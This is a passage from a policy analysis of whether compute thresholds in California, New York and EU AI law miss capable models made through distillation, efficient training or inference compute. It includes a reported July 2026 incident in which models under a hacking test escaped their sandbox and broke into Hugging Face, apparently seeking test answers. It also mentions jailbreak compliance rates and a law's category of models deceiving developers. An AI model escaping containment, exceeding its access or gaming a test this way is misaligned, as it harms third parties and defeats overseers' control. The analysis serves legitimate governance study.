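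The 15% test would sometimes cover less than current state law. If a company pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with 12% more, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26. California's law would cover the model, but Pistillo and Villalobos's test would not. Their test also relies on general prediction loss, which may barely change even when a particular skill improves greatly. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took less than 10% more compute than pre-training GPT-4o, its probable base. Yet o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it reasons longer when answering. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved some results using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

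The same problem affects the EU's rule that a company becomes a modified model's provider once it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. Technology's Legal Edge reports cases where fine-tuning on fairly small data sets quickly had a material effect on capability with far less compute than that, and suggests that a change could be significant well before the threshold.

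### Three possible remedies

A law could count the teacher's training towards the student's total. Casper and colleagues favour this as part of their broad count, and they call leaving it out the "distillation loophole". They understood the Commission's draft guidelines to include teacher models, but the final version excludes the compute used to train them. A full count would also cover a student that learned from several medium-sized teachers. If three teachers were each trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, their student would exceed the EU's threshold even though none of the teachers does.

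When one teacher has many students, including all of the teacher's training compute in each student's total counts the same compute many times. If that compute is instead divided among the students, a company can lower each student's total by producing more students. With 100 students, each one's share of the 2.1 × 10^26 in the example would be 2.1 × 10^24.

Under inherited status, the first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, a student model is covered if its teacher is. The developer doesn't have to add up compute and only needs to know whether the teacher was above the threshold. This rule misses a student distilled from three medium-sized teachers that are each below the threshold, but it is much easier to apply.

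A cost floor limits inherited status to students that cost more than a set amount, which New York's original clause put at $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the student in the worked example would cost about $67,000, or $1.5 million including the cost of generating the text. A $5 million floor would exempt it either way, and a $1 million floor would cover it only if the law counted the cost of generating the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised New York's test as spending at least $5 million to "distill" a model's capabilities, which could easily be taken to include payments for the teacher's answers. But the act counted only the student's final training run. Any fixed floor would also exempt more students as computing gets cheaper.

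### A laboratory distilling its own model

A laboratory that distils its own model knows how much compute it used to train the teacher, how much text it generated with the teacher and how much of that text it threw away. All three remedies are therefore workable, and a regulator can check the figures in one company's records. The laboratory can't plausibly claim that it didn't know the teacher was covered.

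Inherited status is the best fit. A full count would give almost the same result but take more work, and a cost floor would exempt the cheapest students, which a laboratory can produce in large numbers. The regulator would also start with useful information, because training a teacher above 10^26 already makes the laboratory a frontier developer in all three states, whether or not it sells the model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 took a similar approach.

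The rule should cover companies that work together, because otherwise a laboratory could avoid it by having an affiliate train the student. For this reason, Casper and colleagues define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership.

### A stranger training on another company's outputs

A start-up that buys answers from a closed model usually can't know how much compute was used to train that model. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, as with GPT-4, so a full count would often give no clear result. The price of the answers is little help because it reflects what the supplier charges to run the model, which can differ greatly from what the supplier spent on training.

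The AI Office addressed a smaller version of this problem in April 2025. Its draft noted that a company using someone else's model to generate data may be unable to calculate the compute used, and may not know how many answers the supplier discarded. The office proposed to accept reasonable, documented estimates. A company can base an estimate of generation compute on the number of tokens it received, but it has no similar figure from which to estimate the compute used to train the teacher model.

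Inherited status is easier to determine, provided that somebody publishes the teacher's status. California requires companies that train covered models to publish a report with each new one, so a buyer could often work out that a released teacher is above the threshold without knowing its training compute. In the EU, the Commission's list of systemic-risk models would show the teacher's status once the list was published. Lawmakers could also borrow wording from the AI Office's draft, which would have covered a company whose modification took a model past 10^25 only if the company knew, or "can reasonably be expected to know", the original model's training compute. A similar condition could protect a company that bought a data set without being told which model had generated it.

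A cost floor works better here than in the laboratory's case, because a stranger has to buy the text. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the 2 trillion tokens in the example would cost $10 million. Casper and colleagues note that such purchases leave records an auditor can check even when the compute behind them is unknown. But most strangers would buy far less text and use it to train a model they already had.

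None of the remedies will work well against a company that conceals its distillation. The teacher's developer can see how much text a customer generated, but not what the customer trained on it. Governments have begun to treat covert distillation as theft. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a US House committee has unanimously approved a bill against it, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the White House has classed foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. The Center supports the bill but considers its definition of extraction too broad, because the definition relies heavily on terms-of-service violations. It also warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier model's capabilities without its safety guardrails. A law against extraction could deter some covert distillation, but testing and reporting duties for student models would need separate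 rules.

### An openly released teacher

When a developer publishes its model, anyone can see the number of parameters and often the number of training tokens. When both are known, the 6-times rule gives a usable total for training compute, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can also get the model's full output probabilities without permission. All three remedies are therefore easier to apply, but they would cover far more people.

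Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* shows that distillation can take little effort. Its sample program is a few lines long and distils a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model into one with 4 billion, using a public set of mathematics problems. If the larger model were above the threshold and the law had no cost floor, someone running a program like this for coursework could become the developer of a covered model.

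Casper and colleagues leave free and open resources out of their count, arguing that a freely available model already gives everyone its capabilities without effort. Someone who wanted to misuse a student could usually misuse the stronger teacher instead. The argument is weaker when only the teacher needs expensive machines to run. Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that small, powerful models reduce the resources bad actors need, for instance to generate targeted misinformation.

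An exemption for open teachers seems reasonable for developers who didn't train the teacher. It would be too generous to the company that did, which could publish its model and then treat the student as a separate project. The exception that Casper and colleagues suggest for a developer's own recent releases would prevent this for about six months. If a developer's own students inherited the teacher's status, the company couldn't do this for as long as the rule applied.

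### A student of a student

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student generates 1 trillion tokens, and another developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 1.6 × 10^22 operations and training the new model takes 6 × 10^21, for a total of 2.2 × 10^22. A full count would also include training the first student, generating the text it learned from and training the original teacher, which the new model's developer might know nothing about. Adding these brings the total back to 2.12 × 10^26.

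New York's original clause stopped after one generation of distillation. That keeps the rule simple for outsiders but makes it easy to avoid. A laboratory could distil the 500-billion-parameter teacher into a 70-billion-parameter model, then use that model to write the training text for its 8-billion-parameter product. With 2 trillion tokens at each step, the intermediate model would add about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly half a percent of the teacher's compute. The product might not be much worse, because the strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student.

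A law could avoid both problems by tracing distillation from model to model within one company and its partners, and stopping when an unrelated developer distills the next model. The company has records of every step, so it can show which of its models descend from a covered one. An unrelated developer would need records it has no power to demand.

| Case | Who can know the teacher's total | Count the teacher | Inherit its status | Add a cost floor |
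|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory distilling its own model | The laboratory, and a regulator that inspects its records | Workable, but more work than inheritance | Works best | Exempts the cheapest students |
| Stranger using a closed model's outputs | The teacher's developer | Only with very rough estimates | Workable if the teacher's status is public | Useful, since purchases leave records |
| Openly released teacher | Often anyone | Usually workable | Easy to check, but covers very many students | Spares most hobbyists and researchers |
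| Student of a student | Perhaps nobody outside the original company | Needs figures for every earlier model | Workable within one company | Depends on whether the floor applies at each step |

### Harmless students

If a student model inherited its teacher's status with no other condition, the law would cover many harmless models. *MENTOR* (2025), a paper on training small models to use software tools, shows how little a student can take from its teacher. The researchers had a large open Qwen model attempt mathematics problems and kept about 1,270 successful transcripts, which added roughly an hour to their work. They used the transcripts to reward the student during reinforcement learning. The Qwen model is probably below the EU's threshold, at about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP if its 22 billion active parameters processed the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-8B. If it had been above the threshold,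 that hour of work would have been enough for the law to cover the student, a narrow research model.

Under a law based on inheritance, some developers would make student models by accident. Public web pages now contain a great deal of text written by chatbots, and almost any new language model trains on some of it. The law would need an exemption for such text, like the one the European Commission makes for publicly accessible synthetic data.

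A capability condition like the one in New York's original clause would exempt most harmless models, if the law also said how to test for capability. The laboratory can readily supply the evidence, because it already tests the teacher and can run the same tests on the student. A law could presume that the student is covered and let the laboratory use the results to rebut that presumption, much as the EU does for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The laboratory would then do a little extra testing for a weak student and take on the full duties only for a strong one.

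The same presumption would be much harder to justify for developers with no connection to the teacher's developer. Many have neither the teacher's test results nor the staff to produce their own, and a regulator would receive thousands of claims about models that nobody considers dangerous. A cost floor that includes purchased outputs would reduce that number, but it would miss a capable student trained cheaply. Regulators would have to find such a student by testing it, however the law treated its teacher.

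## Checking which capable models the thresholds miss

A capable model can stay below the thresholds because its developer distilled it from a larger model, trained it efficiently, or relies on inference compute for much of its performance. All three reasons can apply to the same model, but they pose different problems for a regulator, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Two public tests allow rough comparisons. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which non-specialists usually get wrong even with a search engine. The AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems a year.

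### Small distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes fine-tuning several small, existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with R1. One of the models, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, scored 9.3% and 49.9%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, without the R1-generated examples, it scored only 47% on the AIME.

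Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. One pass through DeepSeek's examples would add only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the original training, even if each example had 20,000 tokens. The student's total is about a third of the EU's threshold and a twenty-eighth of the American one. DeepSeek's addition is also too small to make it the student's provider under the EU's one-third rule. A law that gave students their teacher's status would still exempt this model, because its teacher, R1, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

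In May 2025 DeepSeek trained an even smaller student, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, on solutions from a newer version of R1. It scored 86.0% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as Alibaba's own 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 85.7%. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems had been public for a much shorter time, it scored 76.3% to the larger model's 81.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, it scored 61.1%, ten points behind the larger model and slightly below Alibaba's own 8-billion-parameter version. The student therefore came close to the larger model in competition mathematics but not in science.

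Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how little compute this kind of training can take. It compares two ways to improve an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and raised the score to 67.6%. Distillation, in which the model wrote answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token, took 1,800 chip-hours and raised the score to 74.4%.

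American companies make capable small models too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion for each token and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. At 40% utilisation, gpt-oss-20b took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. The model scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the same as R1. OpenAI said it had used techniques informed by its most advanced internal models but did not say whether it had trained on those models' outputs.

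The small model was much weaker at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 6.7% correctly without web access, compared with 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b. Models with few parameters have less room to store facts, and good reasoning doesn't make up for that unless the model can look things up.

### Large models trained efficiently

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are a useful comparison because both developers published enough to calculate training compute. Training Llama took more than eleven times as much compute as training V3. Yet in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond to Llama's 51.1%, and fixed 42.0% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified to Llama's 24.5%. The two were level on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. DeepSeek made these measurements itself. Part of V3's advantage in reasoning came from distillation, in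 this case training on outputs from an early R1 model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from efficiency.

The EU's threshold lies between the two models' training compute. Other leading open-weight models of 2025, whose parameters anyone can download, also fall below it, as DeepSeek's does. The compute figures for Qwen3-235B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 are 6 times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, using the counts their developers published. The developers also reported the scores.

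| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24 | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 75.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 79.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 3 × 10^24 | 80.1% |
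| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about 3 × 10^23 | 71.5% |

For comparison, GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after its gpt-oss models, scored 85.7%. Some of the Chinese totals are too low because they leave out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. But Qwen3-235B would reach 10^25 only if the omitted work used more compute than its pre-training, and Kimi K2 only if that work used more than twice as much as its pre-training. Either model would reach 10^26 only if the omitted work used at least 20 times as much compute as its pre-training.

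Later Chinese models performed better with similar amounts of training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, built on the V3 line with more pre-training, and DeepSeek said its post-training used over 10% as much compute as pre-training. If the share wasn't much higher than 10%, the total was a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A variant that reasoned at greater length reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The scores in the table are no longer near the best, and most of the companies in it have since released stronger models. The table therefore shows what was possible below the EU's threshold in 2025, not how much compute the newest models used.

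Leading American companies have also found that their best model isn't always the one with the most training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning was giving better returns than further pre-training, and OpenAI could apply it to a smaller model more quickly.

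In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no figures for individual models, so the strongest ones may be among the minority above the threshold, and outsiders can't tell how close the others came to it. The disclosure also doesn't show whether any used less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put them outside the EU's presumption too.

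Even so, McCandlish's statement is the most important piece of evidence about the American threshold. The Chinese models show that followers can get close to the frontier with little compute, but his statement concerns a company at the frontier. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by international experts, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Yet not all of Anthropic's new models were covered by 2026. The company can still publish safety reports on its exempt models, but SB 53 doesn't oblige it to.

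### Models that gain most from inference compute

The thresholds don't count inference compute, which can greatly improve a trained model's performance. A model can use more compute on a question by reasoning longer, or by producing many answers and choosing among them. It can also run inside software that gives it tools and a memory, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that edits files and runs programs.

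In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how little training the first of these can need. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 350,000 of the compute used to train the base model. They then lengthened the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have ended early. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57% with no further change to its parameters.

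Producing many answers can have a larger effect. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), Liu and colleagues had small models generate many attempts at each mathematics problem, used a separate model to score the steps, and kept the best attempt. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better than Llama 3.1 405B on two mathematics tests. Training the small model took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/200 of the compute used to train the large one. That figure excludes the compute used to train the scoring model and the larger Llama models from which Meta had distilled the small one.

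Both results are for mathematics, where a separate model can score an attempt fairly reliably. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra inference could let a model beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems the smaller model sometimes solved without it. On the hardest problems, more pre-training was the better use of compute. Choosing among many answers doesn't help if none is right, or if nobody can tell which one is.

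Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each of these methods. Most of the methods they reviewed, which included tools, better prompts and choosing among answers, matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough inference. He offers this as an illustration of the gap in the law, and the hundredfold saving is well beyond what Davidson and colleagues typically found.

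A twentyfold gain would let a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP perform some tasks, though probably not all, as well as one trained with 10^26. The gain depends on who is using the model and how much they spend, so a regulator would find it hard to attribute to the model, and the developer may not know about it. Ansari points out that one company often trains a model, another runs it and someone else builds an agent around it, whereas the thresholds concern only the company that trains it.

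Ansari considers whether governments could monitor inference directly, as some have proposed for training. Cloud companies already keep records of their customers, but inference is harder to monitor because it consists of vast numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs, while a large training run is one long job by an identifiable customer. Monitoring requests would also intrude far more on users' privacy. Of the 20 methods Ansari reviewed for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. He rates them as dependable only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. They are weaker still for a small open-weight model on a user's own computer, where no provider sees the requests.

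### How fast the compute requirement falls

The number of capable exempt models depends on how quickly developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was by then improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months.

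| Halving time | Time for a 10^26 capability to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | 20 months |
| 8 months | 27 months |
| 14 months | 47 months |

So the same threshold could stay useful for four years or be badly out of date in a year and a half. The rate of progress also probably varies with model size. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used small models to retest many of the improvements behind the earlier estimate. In those models, the improvements could account for less than a hundredfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Most of the rest appeared only at large scale, mainly from replacing an older design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed.

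That seems to conflict with the rapid improvement in small models' scores. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Densing law of LLMs*, found that the number of parameters an open model needs for a given score was halving about every three and a half months. But the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed and looked at prediction loss, so their estimate excludes gains from distillation and better training text. Xiao and colleagues used test scores, which reflect both, along with any benefit from training on material that resembles the tests. If small models have improved mainly by learning from large ones, their progress depends on someone continuing to train large ones.

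Comparing a single pair of models can also mislead. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the compute. At Ho and colleagues' rate, five months should have cut the compute needed for the same performance by only about a third. Much of the difference probably comes from Meta's choice of a simple dense design over a mixture-of-experts design, which would have needed less compute, so the difference is not a sound measure of five months of progress across the field.

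### How far the exempt models trail

Epoch AI has estimated the same lag in calendar time for several groups. In August 2025 it found that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming chip matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for popular tests. In October 2025 it used an index that combines many tests to put the average lag for open-weight models of any size at about three months. It also estimated that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

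The figures don't agree closely, partly because they cover different models and periods, but they all suggest that a capability first found in a covered model will appear within about a year in an open model, often an exempt one. After that, the first developer's safeguards no longer control who has the capability.

A lag measured on tests is a less reliable guide to the lag on real work. A model can match last year's leader on short questions and still fail more often at tasks that take hours, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Regulators concerned about cyberattacks or weapons should therefore be careful about assuming that a three-month lag on a general index means a three-month lag in dangerous abilities.

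### The Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 incident that tested what the state's law requires when a leading company's models cause harm. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and it had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, apparently because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

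Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state, and accounts differ on why. KQED points to the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which it says covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and says the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. McCandlish says that California's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (Government Operations Agency, November 2026), attributes the gap to the compute threshold. A caption in Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) says the state found that the hack didn't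 meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could mean either the incident definition or the compute threshold.

The statute's wording supports KQED's explanation. Two of the four kinds of incident it lists, stolen or altered model parameters and loss of control, count only if somebody is hurt or killed. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI might have struggled to rely on the exclusion for such tests, because it designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But a regulator would still have had to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

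McCandlish's explanation could also be right. All four kinds of incident involve a "frontier model", so if the models were trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, however serious it was. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute. It is therefore unclear from the secondhand accounts which reason the agency gave, and the review itself is the source to rely on for the state's reasoning.

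Lawmakers would need a different fix for each explanation. Lowering the compute threshold without changing the definition of an incident would not have made this breach reportable, and widening the definition would not have helped if the models were below the threshold. In the law's opening findings, as AGORA reproduces them, legislators called timely reporting essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". A rule that requires reporting only after an injury gives the authorities little warning of emerging risks.

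The announcement that accompanied the review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists recommendations that include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. Two days earlier, on 16 November, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the breach. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the state accuses the company of failing to secure its tests, misleading consumers about safety and withholding information from regulators. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

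The suit's main claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, don't depend on how much compute a company used, so they could also be brought against the developer of an exempt model. But a lawyer quoted by Rubio-Licht calls the arguments novel and untested, and a lawsuit comes only after the damage has occurred.

The July breach does not show that a small model could have done the same at the time, because it involved some of the most capable systems of one of the largest AI companies, running with their safeguards off. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve. If they are right, models that trail the frontier by several months may eventually be able to carry out a similar breach.

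### Severe harm from small models

High scores are only indirect evidence of danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for more direct evidence in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. They gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they used security challenges to train it in hacking.

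The altered model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have slightly increased what people could already do in biology with other open models. OpenAI had an interest in concluding that its release was safe, but it ran a harder test than most developers do because it assumed that an attacker would remove the safeguards. The model is also an unusually good example because it was trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every current threshold for systemic or catastrophic risk. The study can't show how a model trained with the same compute would perform a year later, after several efficiency gains.

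Weaker safeguards are a separate concern. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's best model trailed most in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. An American agency is not a neutral judge of American and Chinese models, but if its results are roughly right, an exempt model could be less capable than a covered one and still more useful to a criminal because it refuses less often.

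The thresholds may also miss narrow biological models. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion tokens in training, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Biden's order would have required a report on it, but the current state laws do not. Its developers voluntarily left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and found that the model performed poorly on them as a result.

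None of these studies documents a small model that contributed to mass casualties or to damage on the scale SB 53 defines. They show that exempt models can reason well, that some refuse very few requests, and that a determined effort in 2025 did not make one of them exceptionally dangerous. Severe harm from a small model is plausible, but lawmakers who regulated for it would be acting on a forecast.

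### Hooker's objection and the filter defence

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was that smaller models keep overtaking larger ones, so the models above any fixed amount of compute can't be expected to remain the most capable. She cites, for example, Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed a year later.

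She also argued that the link between compute and capability is changing. Better data can replace some compute, and tools, longer reasoning and fine-tuning can improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Scaling laws are also poor at predicting the specific abilities that make a model dangerous. Finally, she argued that governments had given little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. No known model had then crossed the American threshold, so it could not address any harm that existing models were causing.

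Her evidence on size is weaker against the laws than it first appears, because they count compute, not parameters. Falcon 180B has more than 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama model, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the Llama model on 15 trillion. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much training compute. This still supports her point, because a fivefold reduction in training compute within a year is enough to move a model across a threshold.

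Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts but dispute what follows from them. Heim and Koessler, like *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, treat compute as only a first filter. Such a filter can miss some capable models and still work if it selects the models regulators most need to learn about.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that new capabilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute. More efficient training lets more people reach a given capability, but companies with the largest budgets can use the same improvements to go further. Regulators who watch the models with the most compute can therefore learn what is coming and prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software before exempt models can attack it. The lag of several months that Epoch AI measured would be the time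 they have to do so.

Some evidence supports the argument. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to language models' progress than better algorithms had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so the leading developers have continued to use more compute while everyone's methods improved.

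McCandlish's disclosure raises a question about what had seemed the safest part of the defence, that the leading companies' most capable models are above the threshold. If the Claude models below 10^26 were all cheaper versions of a stronger covered model, the American threshold still covered the most important model and missed only weaker ones. If some of them were the most capable models available when Anthropic released them, the threshold did not do the one thing its defenders say it does. Telling which is true requires figures for each model, which Anthropic has but the public does not.

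Hooker's objection and the filter defence also lead to different judgments about the EU. Its lower threshold is more likely to include the leading companies' efficient models, and the Commission can examine models below it. The leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 were still exempt because they used a third to a half of the threshold compute. To catch them by compute alone, the EU would have needed a lower threshold, which would also have covered many models that nobody considers dangerous.

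## Setting and updating the compute line

Lawmakers can lower the threshold to cover efficiently trained models, but regulators would then have more developers to supervise. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that growth through 2028.

### How many models a fixed threshold covers

The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the range they considered 90% likely in brackets.

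| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning first projected how much computation the world would spend on AI, then worked out how many training runs of each size it would allow:

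1. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of the past growth in training compute, 6.3 times a year, and a forecast based on chip supply, 3.4 times a year, to which they gave three times as much weight.
2. They assigned 40% of each year's compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
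3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of it, and those ten to a hundred times smaller took about 9%.
4. They filled each size band with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, and repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times with different growth rates and other settings.

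Kumar and Manning's forecasts depend heavily on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest model. At most two companies can train a model that big if it takes half of the year's compute, but as many as 20 can if it takes 5%. The forecasts are so wide partly because they let this share vary from 5% to half.

When the method was used to "predict" the counts for 2020 to 2023, every actual count was within the 90% range. This is a weak test, because the method's parameters had been set with data from the same years. Some counts were also close to the edge of the range. For example, nine models had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by 2021, and the range was 8 to 27.

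The forecast is based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. On the other hand, some of the models in the forecast will never be on the market in Europe or the United States, so the laws there would not apply to them.

Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI figures showing that, by April 2025, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 and two had exceeded 10^26. Six of the 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is within the forecast range. No comparable count for late 2026 seems to be public. The forecast for models above 10^26 may be too high. Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful in July 2026, when the median forecast was rising from 7 to 24. McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude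 models also suggests that companies are training fewer models at that scale than expected. But developers publish so little that outsiders may be missing some.

For a regulator, the number of new models each year matters more than the total, because companies withdraw old ones. The medians imply about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in mid-2026, so at that size it would have more than one new model per employee each year from 2027.

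A threshold below 10^25 would cover many more models. Of the notable models released by the end of 2023, 4 exceeded 10^25, 19 exceeded 10^24 and 54 exceeded 10^23. To cover models by compute alone, a law would need a threshold below 1.7 × 10^24 for Qwen3-8B and below about 3 × 10^23 for gpt-oss-20b. The second figure is close to the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, which at least 201 models had passed by August 2025.

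### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

The forecasts also imply that a lawmaker would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years to keep the number of covered models steady. The median forecast is 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

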